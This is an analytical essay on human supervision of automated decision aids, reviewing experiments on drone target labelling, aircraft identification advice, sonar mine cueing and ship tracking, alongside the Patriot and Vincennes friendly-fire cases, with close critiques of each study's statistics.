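If participants fixed more errors under consent, it is odd that their overall score was hardly any higher. The difference in corrections may have been small. Participants may also have lost correct labels under consent that they would have kept under veto, either because they ran out of time to confirm them or because they stopped to think and changed them to wrong ones. Rebensky and colleagues do not report how many labels participants lost in each way.

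If consent did lose labels through delay, a consent map would have more soldiers not yet labelled and fewer labelled wrongly than a veto map with the same score. For someone choosing a road for a convoy, an enemy marked as friendly is probably worse than a photograph still waiting for a decision, which at least shows that something needs checking.

The evidence about corrections is weaker than the evidence about overall scores. Each of the 41 participants saw only two mislabels per condition, for a total of 82 per condition, and Rebensky and colleagues report no significance test for the share that participants corrected. They are also inconsistent about which condition was best. In their results, failures to correct mislabels increased from advice to consent to veto, but in their discussion they rank consent first and veto last.

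Rebensky and colleagues do not report separate hit and false-alarm rates, so the scores also cannot show whether any condition improved participants' sensitivity or only shifted their response criterion.

### How the drones would have done alone

Rebensky and colleagues did not test the drones without a supervisor, because they expected that a human would always supervise such drones in some form for the foreseeable future. The built-in errors allow a rough estimate of the drones' unsupervised accuracy. If there were 26 soldiers, and the drones missed two and mislabelled another two, they classified 22 correctly, or 84.6 per cent.

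By this arithmetic, the drones alone would have scored about the same as people who labelled every photograph themselves (84.3 per cent) and people who received advice (85.0 per cent). Consent would have improved on the drones alone by 4.5 points and veto by 3.9. Each mission contained four errors to fix, and on balance participants fixed a little over one under consent and almost exactly one under veto. The consent and veto results would count as synergy, although people in the manual condition were not working entirely alone, since the drones still found most of the soldiers.

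The estimate depends on how many targets the percentages are based on. The paper gives 26 targets when it explains the drones' reliability, but elsewhere it lists 24 per mission: 11 friendly, 10 enemy and 3 neutral. If the two missed soldiers were among those 24, the drones alone would have labelled 20 correctly, or 83.3 per cent, which hardly changes the comparison.

If the scores instead covered only the 24 soldiers that the drones photographed, the drones alone would have scored 91.7 per cent, more than any of the teams, so people would have reduced accuracy under every form of oversight. This reading is less likely, because Rebensky and colleagues meant the score to reflect the accuracy of the whole map, to which participants could add missed soldiers. A single mission flown without participants would have shown which reading is correct.

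### Choosing the route

The labels were meant to help people choose a safe road, but the most accurate maps did not lead to the fewest wrong choices. Nobody chose a wrong route under advice, where the maps were among the least accurate. One person chose a wrong route under consent, two under veto and four in the manual condition. Rebensky and colleagues conclude that the middle levels, advice and consent, keep people involved enough to make good decisions without overloading them.

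Seven mistakes in 164 missions are too few to support a strong conclusion. Even the largest difference, between four mistakes in the manual condition and none under advice, could easily be due to chance. If the four people who made those mistakes had been equally likely to make them in either condition, all four mistakes would still have occurred in the same condition one time in eight.

Accurate labels might also have mattered little here because one wrong label was probably not enough to make an unsafe route look safe. Ten enemies were spread over the unsafe routes, probably about three on each. If one was marked as friendly, the map would still show two, enough to warn the participant off. The mistakes that went uncorrected under veto would therefore often have done little harm. They would matter more in a task where each label led to its own action, such as firing at a soldier.

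### Trust, and what longer missions might change

Participants' ratings of their trust in the drones did not differ significantly between conditions. Rebensky and colleagues also counted photographs taken by hand as a sign of distrust, and participants took the most under advice. This measure is hard to interpret because taking a photograph by hand was also the only way to add a soldier that the drones had missed, so a participant who did the job well would be counted as distrustful.

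Two other works analyse trust in more detail. Ficke (2023), in *The Examination of Factors that Influence Trust in a Multi-Agent Team Context*, found that consent, veto and greater trust each predicted better mission performance. But better performance also predicted greater trust, so it is unclear which led to the other. Carmody, Ficke and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Analysis of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams (HATs)*, found that trust rose most when people moved from advice to consent, and also rose when they moved from veto back to manual control. Perceived errors and false alarms were among the most common influences on trust. The Gaming Research Integration for Learning Lab, which worked on the simulator, lists both works and the main paper as publications from the same project, so the two works do not independently confirm the main paper's results.

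An experienced crew on a long patrol might behave quite differently from novices in a five-minute mission. Experience could help the crew spot wrong labels, but hours of mostly correct labels would give complacency far more time to develop, which would probably reduce accuracy more under veto than under consent. The experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

Rebensky and colleagues suggest reducing complacency by displaying the drone's confidence in each label, so that people know which labels to review. Participants in Bartlett and McCarley's coloured-dot task seemed to ignore such numbers. However, they had to judge every image anyway, whereas a drone operator short of time could use the numbers to decide which labels to review first.

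### Earlier experiments with several drones

Consent had a clearer advantage in an earlier experiment. In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had people supervise one, two or four simulated drones under manual control, consent, or "management by exception", which is a veto with a time limit. According to the summary in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), consent led to the best performance and situation awareness, though not always to the lowest workload. Under manual control, performance fell sharply as the number of drones increased. A likely explanation, offered by Rebensky and colleagues, is that manual control did nothing to relieve the operator, and management by exception did not keep the operator involved enough.

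A later study by Ruff's group, which Mitchell and colleagues also describe, found no significant difference between consent and management by exception with either two or four drones, apparently because people didn't use the veto as intended. When the computer announced what it was about to do, they usually did it themselves before the time ran out, so they behaved as if they were in the loop even though the system's rules put them on it.

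In a follow-up with four drones, the researchers varied how long people had to object. They still found no difference in performance between the two arrangements, but shorter time limits raised workload and lowered performance. A one-minute veto window and a five-second one therefore differ in practice, even though both are at the same level of Sheridan's scale.

This may help explain why participants corrected so few errors under veto in Rebensky and colleagues' experiment. The drone's label already counted by the time they could see it, so they could not turn the veto into consent by acting first. They had to go back to decisions that the screen listed as solved. This explanation is a guess, since the tasks also differed in other ways, but it suggests that if a machine announced its decisions before acting, people might still do some of the checking they do when their approval is required.

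Mitchell and colleagues ran an experiment in which the drones carried weapons. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones with orders to destroy a set of targets in 30 minutes. The orders changed during the mission, and some targets became off limits. Three people worked at each of four levels of automated help. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself, and the operator had 30 seconds to stop each action.

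The highest level of automation did best on several measures, but it also led drones to destroy more friendly targets by mistake. The overall performance score did not reveal this problem. Although the score included a heavy penalty for wrongly destroyed targets, the highest level did not score below the others. It scored significantly higher than only one of them, and only in missions with frequent changes of plan.

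Three people per level is a very small sample. The experiment also can't show whether requiring consent would have protected the friendly targets, because Mitchell and colleagues didn't test it. They considered consent similar to a veto with a time limit, but the two differ when someone is too busy with another drone to respond within the 30 seconds, as they did for the inattentive radar operator.

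### The Patriot losses of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system is an example of supervised automation in a real war. Mitchell and colleagues say that it often runs in highly automated modes equivalent to level 6 on Sheridan's scale, where the operator has a limited time to veto the system's action. They consider it particularly prone to errors of commission. During the 2003 Iraq war, which they misdate to 2004, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people.

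The losses show that supervision can fail disastrously, but they are not enough to calculate how accurate the Patriot and its crews were. A false-alarm rate also requires the number of friendly aircraft that the system tracked and correctly left alone. If it left 1,000 alone and shot down two, the rate was about 0.2 per cent; if it left 100,000 alone, about 0.002 per cent. A hit rate requires the number of hostile missiles and aircraft that came within range and the number that the crews engaged.

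Accident records are also a biased sample of what supervisors do. If an operator stops a wrongful launch in time, there is no wreckage and perhaps no investigation, so supervisors' successes are much harder to count than their failures. There is also no matching set of engagements in which the same system, facing the same traffic, needed approval before every launch. A crew working under that rule might have spared both aircraft, but it might also have been too slow to stop an incoming missile, and two friendly-fire incidents can't be used to estimate how often that would happen.

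## Aircraft identification: when people follow or reject advice

Experiments can measure how often people follow wrong advice, which accident records cannot, because the experimenter decides which advice is wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports such an experiment, a 2022 survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's.

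Participants could identify the aircraft by three features: wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. They first completed five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback. In the ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. Features were only partly hidden in the first five test rounds, but a feature could be completely hidden in the five harder ones.

After each first answer, a "team member" usually made a recommendation. The survey described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or "still undergoing testing". Participants then saw their first answer again and could keep or change it. In about one round in nine, they got no recommendation and their first answer was final.

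Participants were in the loop and received advice, as in one of the drone conditions, but they gave an answer before seeing the advice, whereas the drone operators saw it before choosing a label. Comparing participants' answers before and after the advice can show whether it changed a particular decision.

The experimenters made each recommendation right or wrong at random, without using an AI to analyse the aeroplanes. The advice was therefore right about half the time, no better than chance on a two-way choice. Participants would have ignored it had they known this, but they did not know, and half of the descriptions gave them good reason to expect better.

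### How often people changed their answers

Participants switched answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure understates the influence of the advice, because random advice agrees with the first answer half the time. If nobody switched when the adviser agreed, participants switched in nearly half of the rounds where the adviser disagreed.

Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many had little reason to defend their first answer. After AI advice, people who got every practice round wrong switched answers more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for people who got every round right. The exception was the extensively tested human analyst. People switched after this analyst's advice about 24 per cent of the time, however well they had done in practice.

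Horowitz and Kahn mainly asked whether people who know more about AI use it better. They combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice rose from 20 per cent at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent at the top. They interpret this as aversion among people who know nothing about AI, overreliance among people who know a little, and better-balanced reliance among people who know a lot.

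The curve does not establish that, because it shows only how readily people changed their answers. Only half the advice was right, so a high switching rate could mean more switches to right answers, more to wrong ones, or both. The upper end of the curve is also based on relatively few people, since about three-quarters of participants scored below 0.32 on an index that ran to nearly 0.9.

A supplementary analysis of switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one, or the reverse, gives better evidence. Among people who had done badly during practice, improvements rose from around 50 per cent of these switches to nearly 70 per cent as background in AI increased. If a person who is right half the time switched indiscriminately, 50 per cent of these switches would be improvements, so the people with more background in AI were apparently telling good advice from bad.

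### Cadets compared with the public

In May 2025, the same experiment was run at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets with 702 participants from the 2022 survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They analysed only the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

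| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all rounds analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected right AI advice, share of all rounds analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, modelled share of rounds with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, and a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often.

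The figures of 9.0 and 3.9 per cent are shares of all rounds, including those in which the advice was right, so they understate how often people followed advice when it was wrong. The modelled rates of 18.2 and 8.3 per cent cover only rounds with wrong advice, and they adjust for differences between the groups in age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI. They are about twice as high mainly because about half the advice was wrong. For example, the public followed wrong advice 143 times, which is 9.0 per cent of all 1,592 rounds but about 18 per cent of the roughly 800 in which the advice was wrong.

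The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret, because they seem to include rounds in which a participant gave the right answer, the AI agreed and the participant kept that answer. Kahn and colleagues describe selecting rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the number of rounds suggests that they kept the others too. The 702 members of the public had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in 45 per cent of rounds, which makes about 1,580 rounds with advice. The analysis includes 1,592, and disagreements alone would have come to about half that.

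A cadet whose first answers are right 77 per cent of the time would appear to reject right advice in 38.5 per cent of all rounds even if she followed every recommendation. Right advice comes in half the rounds and agrees with her first answer in 77 per cent of those, so she has no reason to switch. If she ignored every recommendation, the figure would be 50 per cent. These two extremes are less than 12 points apart, and the real cadets' 44.4 per cent is about midway between them.

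The range would be wider for a group whose first answers were less accurate, so the similar percentages do not show that cadets and the public were equally averse to AI. The percentages also do not support the claim by Kahn and colleagues that both groups were far more prone to rejecting right advice than to following wrong advice, because much of what the researchers count as rejection may have been agreement.

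### What the advice did to accuracy

The same counts give a rough estimate of whether the advice helped. If exactly half of the advice was right, the public received right advice in 796 rounds and switched to the correct answer in about 78 of them. They also switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 143 times. On balance, the advice reduced their correct answers by about 65, or four percentage points of accuracy. Cadets gained about 29 correct answers and lost 20, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

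One would expect accuracy to fall when advice is no better than a coin toss and people do better than that on their own. The advice then contradicts more of their right answers than their wrong ones, so switching lowers accuracy even if people are equally willing to switch in both cases.

The same behaviour would help if the adviser were more accurate. If 90 of every 100 recommendations were right and the public responded at the same rates as before, they would correct about nine wrong answers and change about two right answers to wrong ones. They might still do worse than the adviser alone, as people did in the coloured-dot experiments. The aeroplane experiment did not use a real AI, so its results cannot show whether there is synergy.

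The experiment also could not produce errors of omission, the type of automation bias in which people fail to act because the system does not prompt them. Every round asked for an identification, and the rounds without advice gave participants no second chance to answer.

Participants may also have kept their answers for several reasons: they may distrust algorithms, be sure of what they saw, or be reluctant to go back on an answer that the screen has just shown them again. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate active distrust from confidence in one's own answer. Comparing responses to the AI and the human analyst helps a little, since a dislike of algorithms should make people switch less for the AI. Neither the cadets nor the matched public switched less for the AI to any significant extent.

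Advice may also do less harm when it arrives after the first answer than when it arrives with the picture. People who have already answered have at least looked at the wings and tail. If they saw the advice first, they might look only for features that confirm it. Testing this would require an experiment that varies when the advice appears while keeping the pictures and the advice the same.

### Whether training explains the difference

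Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets better at judging when to trust advice, although they say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, with about 14 per cent answering both questions of a short quiz correctly, compared with 0.3 per cent of the full public sample. They were also less inclined to think AI is generally more accurate than people.

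A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aeroplanes. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the matched public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. Someone who has recognised the tail has a reason to resist a wrong recommendation, unlike someone who guessed. If so, training in aircraft recognition, or just taking the task seriously, could produce the same difference without any special understanding of AI.

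Kahn and colleagues included practice scores in their statistical model, and cadets still had about 60 per cent lower odds of following wrong advice. But five practice rounds are a very poor measure of a person's skill. If everyone in the public group had the same ability, chance alone would give their practice scores a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, and the actual figure was 25. Because the scores varied mostly by luck, adjusting for them removes little of the real difference in skill, and the rest would tend to appear in the model as an effect of West Point.

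In the same model, which controlled for group, people's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. The model therefore does not support the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. Another part of their education, such as practice in making decisions under pressure, could still matter, but the experiment did not measure it.

The three years between the surveys are another problem. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aeroplane task had not changed and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably not changed much either. The first point is convincing, but the second is less so, because they also say that the spread of AI tools since 2022 undoubtedly explains some of the cadets' greater background in AI. Students at an ordinary American university in 2025 might have resembled the cadets more than the 2022 public did.

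The groups differed in other ways too. The public sample came from nine countries, and 57 per cent of its members were female, compared with 28 per cent of the cadets. The cadets' course director emailed 529 of them, and 236 volunteered, earning a tiny amount of course credit for finishing. People who volunteer for their own instructor's study may read the screens more carefully than members of a commercial survey panel.

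Careful reading could also explain the best evidence for the training hypothesis. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the description said that the adviser was extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it said that the adviser was still in testing. For the matched public, the rates were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. An army would want its officers to learn to ask how much testing a system has had. In this experiment, however, doing so could not make anyone more accurate, because the two advisers were wrong equally often.

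These switching rates also need some caution because they imply an overall rate of 11.6 per cent for the public and 6.5 per cent for cadets, while the paper's summary tables give 23 and 14 per cent. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, but the public switched more often than cadets in both sets of figures.

A fairer test would randomly assign some cadets to take the AI training early, then compare them with classmates who had not yet taken it. The finding that these cadets followed wrong advice less often is fairly secure, but the reason for it remains unclear without such a test.

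### Explanations and the choice of explanation

The survey's participants were told how much testing their adviser had supposedly undergone, but not why it classified a particular aeroplane as hostile. If the adviser had pointed to the tail shape, for example, they could have checked it themselves. Hood (2023) tested how explanations affect human-AI teams in *The Devil You Don't Know*, a monograph from the US National Intelligence University.

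Experienced professionals were more accurate when the AI's recommendations came with more explanation. They said that they also relied on the AI more, but their decisions showed that they did not. The explanations therefore probably either helped them choose when to rely on the AI or improved their own judgement. Either would be more useful than a general increase in agreement with the AI. The mismatch between what they said and what they did also suggests that questionnaires may not measure reliance accurately.

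People who considered themselves experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. When the professionals could choose how much explanation they received, they disliked the AI less and were more accurate, whichever level they chose. Hood concludes that having the choice may matter more than the amount of explanation.

People who did not consider themselves experts were significantly more likely to accept the AI's recommendations when the format changed each time. An unfamiliar format is no evidence that a recommendation is right, so designers who measure success by acceptance could easily mistake confusion for trust.

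### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight from Bandar Abbas, Iran, to Dubai, killing about 290 people. The ship's AEGIS combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed the results to the crew. The captain turned the firing key himself, so a human was in the loop.

Some recent writers treat this as a case of people rejecting a machine that was right. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) state in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that AEGIS identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but that the crew did not seem to recognise this. The West Point paper goes further and says the crew rejected a correct identification, which would make the disaster an example of algorithm aversion.

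The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) confirms that the aircraft was climbing, but not that AEGIS had identified it as civilian. In a review included with the report, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that AEGIS "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The crew had to make that decision. In Crowe's view, nothing from the sensors clearly showed that the aircraft was not an F-14 fighter.

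According to the ship's recordings, the aircraft climbed steadily from take-off and sent a Mode III transponder code, which airliners use but an attacker could have used as a disguise. One operator's equipment also briefly registered a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, but the airliner was not sending it. Atmospheric conditions were extending the equipment's reach, and the operator had to move its range setting by hand to follow the airliner, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

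The operator announced an F-14, and the crew entered that label into the system. The first mistake was therefore to trust a single instrument reading too much, or to attribute it to the wrong aircraft. This mistake is closer to automation bias than to algorithm aversion, although the equipment never recommended that label.

The second mistake came in the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, when a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. His own console would have shown it climbing. Medical specialists who advised the inquiry suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which people reject information that does not fit what they expect. The captain's main air-defence adviser passed the report on without checking his own display, and later testified that he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable.

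People in the survey also had to reconsider a first answer in the light of new information, and the extensively tested human analyst persuaded even those who had done well in practice. The resemblance is loose because, unlike the survey participants, the crew was fighting gunboats on a ship heeling over at 30 knots, and the officer had worked with his colleagues for years. The captain had several people checking the aircraft for him, but by the end they were mostly repeating one another. Both cases show why it matters whether new information comes from the instruments or from another person who may already have made up his mind.

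In some of the Patriot losses of 2003, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the system was in a mode that required human approval, and an operator approved an engagement based on a wrong identification. Requiring human approval did not stop these Patriot crews from accepting a machine's wrong label, or the *Vincennes* crew from misidentifying an aircraft themselves and then misreporting the data that counted against their identification.

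It is uncertain whether a correct altitude reading would have saved the airliner. Crowe thought that one report was unlikely to have been decisive. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Under this default, which amounted to a very low response criterion, the crew needed evidence to call the aircraft harmless, and the airliner did not answer their radio warnings. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought instead that the report of a descent might have been pivotal.

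Both men were reviewing the conduct of their own forces, and the inquiry did not have the airliner's flight recorder. The inquiry's conclusion that the captain acted reasonably deserves more caution than the ship's recordings, which contradict both the crew's account and Crowe's first public statement. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had described the aircraft as diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its air corridor, but it was flying more slowly, climbing and inside the corridor.

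The large screens the captain relied on could not show altitude in real time. To check the report that the aircraft was descending, he or his adviser would have had to look away to a smaller console during the last seconds before firing. Crowe recommended that the Navy look into showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

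## Naval search: automatic cues for mines and hostile ships

Mine-hunting crews spend much of their time looking at sonar images of the seabed, collected by a ship or an underwater drone. An operator searches the images for objects shaped like mines, though the whole area may contain none. Automatic target cueing software draws a box or circle around anything that looks like a mine. The operator then decides what each object is, whether or not the software marked it, so she is nominally in the loop for all of them.

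In practice, the operator has more control over marked objects than over unmarked ones. She can reject the mark if the software circles a rock, but if it fails to circle a mine and she scrolls past, the mine stays off the chart without anyone having made a decision about it. The team's accuracy therefore depends partly on how the marks affect her search of the unmarked seabed.

### How a mark changes a search

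According to *Errors in visual search*, an eye-tracking study, a cue can reduce errors by directing people's eyes to places they would have skipped or by helping them recognise what they are looking at. A cue can also do harm if people stop searching once they have checked it.

In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) measured both the help and the harm from cues, using letters instead of mines. They analysed data from 163 people who looked for a tilted T among tilted Ls on a noisy background. Each picture had twelve letters, and a third of the pictures included a T. One group searched without help. In a second group, a red circle marked the T in 75 per cent of the pictures that had one, and an L in the others. In a third group, the circle marked the T in only 25 per cent of the pictures that had one. Both groups with circles also saw one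 around an L in half of the pictures without a T.

| Share of Ts found | No circles | Circles mostly right | Circles mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the circle marked the T | – | 89% | 84% |
| When the circle marked an L | – | 42% | 62% |
| All pictures with a T | 63% | 78% | 67% |

The mostly right circles helped overall, but when they marked the wrong letter, people missed more than half of the Ts. The search times suggest that this happened because people stopped looking sooner. When there was no T to find, people without circles searched for about 4.4 seconds before giving up. People with mostly right circles gave up after 3.5 seconds if the picture had no circle and 3.3 seconds if it had one. People with mostly wrong circles searched for as long as those with none and found unmarked Ts about as often.

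If people kept searching as they did when the circles were mostly right, the circles would stop being useful once they marked fewer than about 45 per cent of the Ts. People seem to adjust to a poor cue, given time. The danger is probably greatest when software has worked well for months and is then used on a new type of mine or a rockier seabed, because the operator will still have the habits she formed when it was reliable.

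The benefit is surprisingly large. Treated as a yes/no opinion, the mostly right circle was weak, with a d′ (sensitivity) of about 0.7. Combining that ideally with the unaided group's d′ of 2.1 gives only 2.2, yet the group with these circles reached 2.9. The ideal formula assumes that an aid adds evidence without changing how well people gather their own, but a circle does change this by showing them where to look. The absence of a circle was also an accidental clue, because pictures without one never had a T. People don't seem to have noticed, since they were no more accurate on those pictures than the group that never saw circles.

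One remedy is to delay the cues until the person has searched the image. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared cues delayed in this way with cues that appeared together with the mammogram. People missed fewer cancers overall with the delayed cues and raised no more false alarms. This comparison was not possible in the aeroplane survey, because the advice always came after the first answer. Kunar also let people call up the cues when they wanted them, but few did.

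### Two mine detectors of equal sensitivity

The designer of a cueing system must also choose how readily it marks objects. Navies generally prefer a low threshold, since a missed mine can sink a ship. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) tested how that choice affects the operator. Seventy adults from a Canadian university, aged 20 on average, searched real sonar images, half of which contained an artificial mine inserted by the researchers. Participants clicked on the mine or on a box labelled "no mine".

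Each participant completed two blocks of 50 images alone and two blocks of 100 with an aid that drew a rectangle around suspected mines. The aid had a strict setting in one of the aided blocks and a lenient setting in the other, and half the participants had the lenient setting first.

| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines marked (hit rate) | 78% | 90% |
| Mine-free images marked (false-alarm rate) | 12% | 24% |
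| Aid's accuracy alone | 83% | 83% |
| Aid's sensitivity (d′) | about 2.0 | about 2.0 |
| Accuracy of people using the aid | 81% | 82% |

People working alone were right 70 per cent of the time in their first block and 84 per cent in their second. By then they were as accurate as the aid, and using it did not make them more accurate. Two independent classifiers that are each right about 83 per cent of the time could exceed 90 per cent by combining their evidence ideally, so these pairs missed nearly all of the possible gain.

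Participants' sensitivity and confidence in their own ability were both significantly lower with the lenient aid than in the second unaided block. With the strict aid, neither differed significantly from the unaided block. However, the two aid settings did not differ significantly from each other, which weakens the evidence against lenient aids. Practice may also explain some of the shortfall. Participants were told during the second unaided block that the aid was being recalibrated, so that block presumably came between the two aided ones. If most of the learning happened early, people who used the lenient aid first would have lost more from inexperience than the others gained from extra practice.

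*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found a similar result with an aid that was 85 per cent reliable and prone to false alarms. People were less accurate with the aid, which also made them more willing to report a target.

Knocton and colleagues told half of their participants which setting the aid was using and how many false alarms to expect. The uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the aid did, with a response criterion of 1.12 under the strict setting and 1.01 under the lenient one. The informed participants' criterion hardly changed (1.12 and 1.09). They also trusted the aid more, although neither group's trust depended on the setting. Telling people the false alarm rate made no significant difference to their sensitivity or confidence.

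The uninformed participants were drifting in the right direction, although Knocton and colleagues consider the drift undesirable because mines were equally common under both settings. Participants were already far too reluctant to report mines, and with mines in half of the images and both errors equally harmful, the best criterion is zero. The script for informing participants also overstated how common false alarms were. It gave their rate as 24 or 12 per cent of "the trials", but those were the rates for mine-free images. As a share of all images, they were 12 and 6 per cent.

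The two settings produced only small differences in the experiment, but the choice between them could matter more with different operators. Suppose one operator examines only what the aid marks, confirming 90 per cent of the marked mines and rejecting three-quarters of the false marks. On the experiment's mix of images, she would be right 87.5 per cent of the time with the lenient aid and 83.6 per cent with the strict one. Suppose a second operator accepts every mark but also searches the unmarked images, where he finds 80 per cent of the remaining mines and adds no false alarms. He would be right 87 per cent of the time with the lenient aid and about 92 per cent with the strict one.

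Two aids with the same sensitivity (d′) can therefore produce teams that perform quite differently. The better setting depends on which of the aid's mistakes the operator can correct, so a navy choosing a detector needs to consider more than its d′.

### Searching while short of sleep

The participants in Knocton and colleagues' experiment were novices, and presumably rested. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) recruited 41 active-duty military personnel with formal training in undersea threat detection and kept them awake for about 24 hours. They excluded five who might have slept and analysed the other 36.

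Each person did four searches, starting at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., about half past midnight and 7 a.m. the next day. One of the two daytime searches had no cues, and the other three did. People had up to three hours for each search, though most finished in well under two. Each search covered a long strip of real sonar data with five objects of the type that mattered most and five of other types. Cues appeared as dashed circles. Operators had to accept or reject each cue, then classify the object and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

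The cues made almost no difference to detection when people were alert. The average hit rate was 79.4 per cent with cues and 78.7 per cent without, a difference of about one object in the 180 that the whole group had to find. The false-alarm rates were 82.1 per cent with cues and 80.2 per cent without. These rates look very high mainly because Smith and colleagues counted a correct rejection only when an operator correctly labelled another type of target or rejected a wrong cue, and not when an operator scrolled past a rock. When the software circled the wrong thing, operators accepted the cue only about 27 per cent of the time.

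They also rejected about 22 per cent of the correct marks. The 78 per cent they accepted almost exactly matches the share of targets they found without marks. This suggests that they were already looking at most of the targets but had difficulty recognising them, which a circle does little to help. The people searching for letters, by contrast, were hurrying through hundreds of pictures and could easily overlook a T.

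Smith and colleagues withheld the software's hit and false-alarm rates for security reasons, so there is no AI-alone baseline. They say only that the software resembled systems now in use.

As people grew tired, their detection held up but their judgement of it got worse:

| | Daytime, with cues | Around 12:30 a.m. | 7 a.m. next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 79% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| False-alarm rate | 82.1% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
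| Average time taken | 103 minutes | 84 minutes | 73 minutes |
| Confidence when right (1 to 5) | steady, about 3.6 on average | | |
| Confidence in false alarms (1 to 5) | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.46 |
| How well confidence separated hits from false alarms | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the cues (1 to 7) | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |

A score of 0.5 means that confidence did not separate hits from false alarms at all, and 1 means that it separated them perfectly. The decline came from rising confidence in false alarms. It was modest, but it matters because commanders use the confidence ratings to decide what to send to inspect or destroy an object. If a tired operator is more confident in her false alarms, a commander may send a team to a fish trap before a real mine.

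The experiment can't show whether the cues kept detection steady through the night, because nobody searched without cues while tired. Smith and colleagues doubt that the cues were responsible, since operators in their earlier work kept up their performance during a similar night without any. Experience and practice are more likely explanations, especially as people got faster with each search.

The drop in trust might also come from using an imperfect system three times rather than from tiredness. Despite the drop, people accepted wrong marks and rejected right ones about as often at the end as at the beginning, so a trust questionnaire would have given a misleading picture of how they used the software.

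### Finding the hostile ship

Cueing was far more useful in a task where people had to keep track of several moving objects. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) recruited 128 people online and analysed data from 126. Each participant steered a ship on a screen with six other ships, one of which was always hostile. The hostile ship either closed in on the participant's ship ("hunting") or copied its movements at a distance ("shadowing"). Each of the six ships strayed from its plan on about a quarter of its moves. Participants made between 5 and 35 moves, watching how the other ships responded, then named the hostile ship and its behaviour, which they had a one in twelve chance of guessing correctly.

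Participants completed eight trials alone, then sixteen with an aid. From the sixth move onwards, the aid highlighted the ship whose movements best fitted hunting or shadowing. The highlighted ship was the hostile one 87 per cent of the time. With the aid, participants were right in 75 per cent of trials. Patton and colleagues report a gain of about 25 per cent, presumably meaning percentage points, since unaided participants in their earlier experiments were right about half the time. Participants also needed fewer moves with the aid, about 16 instead of 20.

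This is augmentation without synergy, though the gap between the team and the aid is probably smaller than 12 points. Patton and colleagues describe their accuracy score in one place as naming both the ship and its behaviour, and in another as naming only the ship. Participants chose the highlighted ship in 87 per cent of all trials and in 71 per cent of those where it was wrong. These figures imply that they picked the right ship 78 to 82 per cent of the time, so the 75 per cent accuracy score probably required the behaviour to be right as well.

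By the same figures, participants would have rejected about four wrong highlights and nine correct ones in 100 trials. They rejected a larger share of the wrong highlights than of the correct ones, so they were somewhat better than chance at spotting the aid's mistakes. But correct highlights were so much more common that the overrides still lowered the team's accuracy.

Stopping early may also have reduced accuracy. The aid improved as it gathered evidence, and in simulations its accuracy levelled off at 94 per cent after about 24 moves. Participants who made more moves were generally more accurate, but those with an aid stopped after 16 moves on average.

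Half of the participants also saw a written reason for each highlight, such as that Ship 2 had shadowed them on 13 of the previous 15 moves. Those who saw reasons trusted the aid slightly more (5.49 against 5.03 on a seven-point scale). They were not significantly more accurate, and they followed wrong highlights about as often (74 against 68 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance). They do seem to have read the reasons, because they paused for longer when the text first appeared.

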